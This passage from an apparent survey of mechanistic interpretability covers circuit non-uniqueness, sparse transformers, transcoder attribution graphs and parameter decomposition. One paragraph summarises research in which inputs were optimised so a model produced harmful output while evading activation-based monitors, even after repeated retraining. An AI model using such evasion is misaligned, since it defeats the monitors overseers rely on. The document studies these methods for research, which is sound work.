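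The studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the settings fixed. Mahale changed the settings, and some of those changes alter the problem the circuit has to solve. Copying also depends largely on previous-token and induction heads, whereas IOI involves more kinds of head.

The search methods differ as well. Mahale used the edge attribution patching family. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested one such method, EAP-IG, by keeping as many of its highest-ranked edges as ACDC kept. In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits had accuracies of 2% to 15%, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC. So some of the variety in Mahale's results may come from circuits that work poorly.

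Several experiments could narrow the disagreement. Calculating kappa for the 75 copying circuits would show whether circuits that transfer well also make unrelated errors. Another experiment could limit Mahale's comparison to IOI circuits that pass a common accuracy test and come from the same kind of ablation. If the statements about them still flipped often, differences in quality and task could not be the reason. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, which Bayat Makou and colleagues also used, but has not yet done so.

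Neither study shows whether a model contains several independent mechanisms for one task. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that researchers would have to remove several circuits together to find out.

A toy example suggests that the most useful tests may be those of what the rest of the network can do without the circuit. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post, describes a small network in which several circuits passed every test of whether the circuit itself could restore or disrupt the behaviour. Testing the rest of the network without the circuit singled out one set of nodes, but did not distinguish between versions of that circuit with different edges.

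### Do explanations need to be unique?

Some researchers think a circuit only has to be useful. If it lets an engineer predict or change the model's behaviour, it may not matter that another circuit works equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and co-workers cite Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS as an example of this view.

The usual reply is that a circuit that worked in one set of tests may not work in the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as an example. Suppose changing certain activations makes a model refuse harmful requests. The experiment shows that this change affects refusal on the tested prompts, but not that the activations are the refusal mechanism or that the change will work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards).

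Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Rival explanations may likewise make the same predictions on every test so far and different ones on the first new test. Usefulness must also be judged against a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that detected responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar result, in which a simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

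On another view, several explanations can all be true because they describe one mechanism in different ways. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, posit different basic quantities but predict the same motion. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations cannot be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of detail. Even the full circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. Phantom specialisation is the best experimental support for this view, since it suggests that circuits with different edges can be versions of one computation.

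But some explanations conflict even at the same level of detail. Méloux and co-workers fixed both the goal of the explanation and the way of simplifying the network, and still found incompatible explanations of one XOR network. The analogy with physics is also limited, because the two forms of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, whereas two circuits may predict different results when someone removes an edge that only one of them contains. "Early layers" and "late layers" also mean different things in a legal filing. Researchers therefore have to show in each case that the differences are harmless, as Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to do.

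When several explanations fit the evidence equally well and are equally simple, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them.

The most sceptical position is that non-uniqueness limits the causal approach itself. It borrows from the philosophy of mind the idea of multiple realisability, that the same mental state could occur in physically different systems. If a network can produce one behaviour through many activation patterns and pathways, breaking it into causal parts may never give reliable control. The Hydra effect in Chinchilla supports this view.

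Bailey and co-workers provided further evidence in 2024 by testing monitors designed to detect harmful behaviour from a model's activations. They optimised inputs so that the model still produced harmful output while its activations looked harmless, and the monitors missed almost all of these cases. They repeatedly retrained a monitor on the successful attacks, but new attacks got past it more than 70 times in a row.

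This is strong evidence against relying on a fixed list of suspicious activation patterns, but weaker evidence against causal methods, because the monitors only read activations. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this kind of correlational evidence from experiments that change the activations and measure the result, which is how McGrath and colleagues discovered the Hydra effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also notes that neural networks are unusually open to investigation, since researchers can observe and change every part.

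For behaviours with several sufficient pathways, *Causal Entanglement in Neural Networks* recommends a wider range of interventions, such as interchange interventions, because these can rule out explanations that simple deletions cannot. Even so, incompatible explanations can pass interchange interventions too. When context determines which pathways the network uses, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish those pathways.

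## Changing the model or the units to get cleaner circuits

The circuits described so far consist mostly of parts that the architecture supplies, such as attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons. Some of the overlap between these circuits may come from this choice of parts rather than from the computation. For example, in the small network that computes "p and q", the variables look mixed together in single neurons but separate in the right combinations of neurons.

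Researchers have tried to get cleaner circuits by training networks whose neurons have few connections or by describing ordinary networks in terms of new units. Both approaches have produced smaller circuits, but a smaller circuit is not necessarily unique.

### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the stream's vector). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI prevented this by training models with most of the weights forced to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and reduced the number of nonzero weights over about the first half of training. In their sparsest models, roughly one weight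 in 1,000 is nonzero.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations each, such as a single or a double quotation mark. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task by training a mask that switches parts on or off, much as Edge Pruning does. The parts were individual neurons, channels inside attention heads, and reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two such parts.

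They tested each circuit in two ways:

- Sufficiency: they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training data. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
- Necessity: they ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task became much worse.

On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted. Almost every weight in a dense model is nonzero, so a circuit with the same parts has more edges by definition. Even so, a reader has far fewer connections to follow in the sparse models' circuits.

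### Two circuits in a sparse model

The clearest example is the task of closing a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, so it ignores the text in between.
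3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the last token, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 edges in total, including those to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope researchers could trace such a circuit without choosing a task first. This looks less likely for harder tasks, since their circuit for tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string uses channels with 100 edges in total.

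Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. This explanation correctly predicted that the full model would fail on long nested lists, where the average should become too weak. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused errors. Both failures depend on the circuit's use of an average, and the long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability.

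Attention layers 2 and 3 both write the depth of the list into the same channel, and their values are highly correlated. Gao and colleagues found that zeroing layer 3's contribution raised the loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a scaled copy of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. They concluded that layer 3 mostly amplifies layer 2, so they removed layer 3 from the circuit and strengthened layer 2 to compensate. The published circuit is small partly because of this manual merging. They warn that such merging can hide real differences between parts, though they think it was harmless here.

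### Smaller circuits and unique circuits

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the quotation-mark circuit as both sufficient and necessary. A circuit can be both without being unique, as the six-part Boolean network showed. A different set of components might have worked as well, as with the *Lion King* neurons.

The circuits may not be minimal either. The search often left in parts that made no difference, which the researchers removed by hand from the circuits they studied closely. The results also depend on mean ablation, which sets the parts outside the circuit to their average values. In early experiments, the circuits did much worse when those parts took values from other inputs instead. After each search, the researchers rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits to improve its score, and they are unsure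 whether this is justified in general.

Researchers could test uniqueness directly with little extra work, because the search already runs 256 times for each task and model while a tuning program adjusts its settings. They could compare the best of these runs and count the edges that the circuits share. If several good circuits shared few edges, forcing weights to zero would have made circuits smaller without making them unique. This is a real possibility, because earlier results on tiny networks found that penalties that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness. But those penalties were much milder than a fixed limit of one weight in 1,000.

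Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a single weight in a sparse model has one function. They zeroed a weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. One rule describes words about speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

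To score a rule, they restored the weight only at the tokens the rule picks out. Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 with the weight zeroed everywhere. If restoring the weight at the chosen tokens lowers the loss to 2.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. A rule passes if it accounts for at least 75%, all the other tokens account for at most 25%, and it picks out no more than half of the text. The table shows how many of the sampled MLP weights, not counting zeros, had a rule that passed reliably on new text:

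| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short explanation of this kind. The test also changes only one weight at a time, so a weight with a duplicate elsewhere would seem to do little. Very few weights in dense models have a large effect on their own, which may be partly because weights duplicate or offset one another.

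### The cost, and a link to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Current chips are fast because they process large blocks of numbers at once, which is inefficient when the nonzero weights are scattered. At a fixed size, sparser models are also less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect sparse models to match frontier models.

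They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small maps that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. They also trained for good predictions when one model ran the early layers and the other ran the later ones.

Researchers found a channel in a four-layer sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and changed it from "double" to "single". When they applied this change to the dense model through the bridge between the two models, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

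Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results show that the bridge finds a direction in the dense model that controls the answer, but the dense model may not use that direction in the same way. Makelov and colleagues found directions that control an answer only when someone intervenes.

### One feature instead of a chain of copies

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic changed the units instead of the model. They used transcoders, which are extra networks trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input. A transcoder makes this prediction using many features, only a few of which are active on any token. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

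An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP block. If several blocks in a row strengthen the same signal, as the two attention layers did in the bracket circuit, each block's transcoder has to learn the signal again. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of block ℓ is therefore a sum over features from all layers up to ℓ:

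ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), for every layer k ≤ ℓ,

where a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k and W(k→ℓ) describes what those features write to block ℓ.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced all of these features with features in layer 1. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer version.

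In these graphs, called attribution graphs, the nodes are the features active on one prompt, the prompt's tokens and the possible outputs. An edge's strength is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight that connects it to the later one. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

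Merging copies can also remove a real step. In the Copenhagen example, the features from ordinary transcoders activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues say that if it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents the mechanism.

Transcoder training encourages such shortcuts. Suppose one MLP block computes "x and y", and the next uses that result to compute "x and y and z". A faithful imitation would have one feature in each layer. But a single early feature could detect x, y and z together and write both results, while another handles the case where x and y are present without z. The outputs would be the same on every input, but the graph would have no edge from "x and y" to the final result.

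The training penalty for an active feature depends on the combined length of everything it writes. If each result has length 1, two features that write one result each get a total penalty of about 1 + 1 = 2, while a single feature that writes both gets about √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4. A further step limits the penalty on strong features, but the single feature still gets the smaller penalty.

### What the graphs leave out

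Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer research model with a transcoder. With the largest transcoder, the model chose the same next token as before on about half of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right without being very confident. To study a single prompt, they add the difference between the real output and the transcoder's prediction at each layer and token, so the corrected version matches the original model exactly.

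The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), there is one at each token position and layer. Error nodes affect later nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back from the answer can end at one without an explanation. For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens with the cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with ordinary transcoders. For a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes.

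The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but omits the important step, in which an induction head finds the name because it came after "Aunt". A graph of the IOI circuit would have the same problem, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs.

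### Testing the graphs on the original model

A graph describes the imitation, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from Jordan's name to basketball and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing either the Jordan features or the sport features strongly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had less effect on the other group of features. This fits the finding by Chughtai and colleagues that contributions from separate sources add up in factual recall.

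For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the approximate size. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning, with 6 and 6, predicts 92.

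Ameisen and colleagues also found that the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. One layer after an intervention, the imitation and the original model changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The two diverged more over later layers, especially in the size of the changes. They suspect that this happens because the imitation holds the normalisation factor constant. Rushing and Nanda had found that changes in this factor account for part of self-repair.

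The tests are also more favourable than an ordinary ablation. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so heads could not compensate by attending elsewhere, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. For many tests, the researchers chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

None of these experiments shows that a graph is unique, and two transcoder-based imitations of the same model gave graphs with different path lengths for the same prompt, which is evidence that it is not. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a single step in one graph may correspond to several in another.

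### Dividing up the weights

Transcoders imitate a network's calculations with a different kind of function, while parameter decomposition divides the network's own weights into parts that add up to the originals. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), applies parameter decomposition to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, dividing all the weights except the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations.

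Each part reads one direction in the activations and writes another. A separate network learns which parts are needed at each token, and training rewards it for choosing few of them. The model's output should then stay the same when any combination of the unneeded parts is wholly or partly removed. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), tested random combinations. The new method also searches for the most damaging ones.

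This requirement changes which parts count as redundant. If two parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both doesn't change the output, so most circuit searches could discard them. But removing only one does change it, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as necessary. A similarly strict test left the six-part Boolean network with a single minimal circuit.

The rule does not solve the problem of spares, because if two parts are interchangeable, a set containing either one would pass and training could select either. Parameter decomposition can remove ambiguity caused by cancellation but not ambiguity caused by duplication.

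In practice, the method also falls short of its own requirement. About 205 parts were active per token, 2% of those in use. With only these parts active, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The average KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 when the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps, and 25 when it ran for 160. Removing the wrong combination of seemingly unnecessary parts can therefore do severe damage, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks may not be desirable.

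The results suggest that attention heads are often the wrong units. Most of the parts found in attention layers spanned several heads, so apparent cooperation between heads may be one calculation that the architecture splits among them. Some overlap remains even in the new units. In the second layer, one part that responds to certain forms of "to be" pairs with each of two others. One pair detects "it" followed by such a verb, and the other plays a mostly overlapping role.
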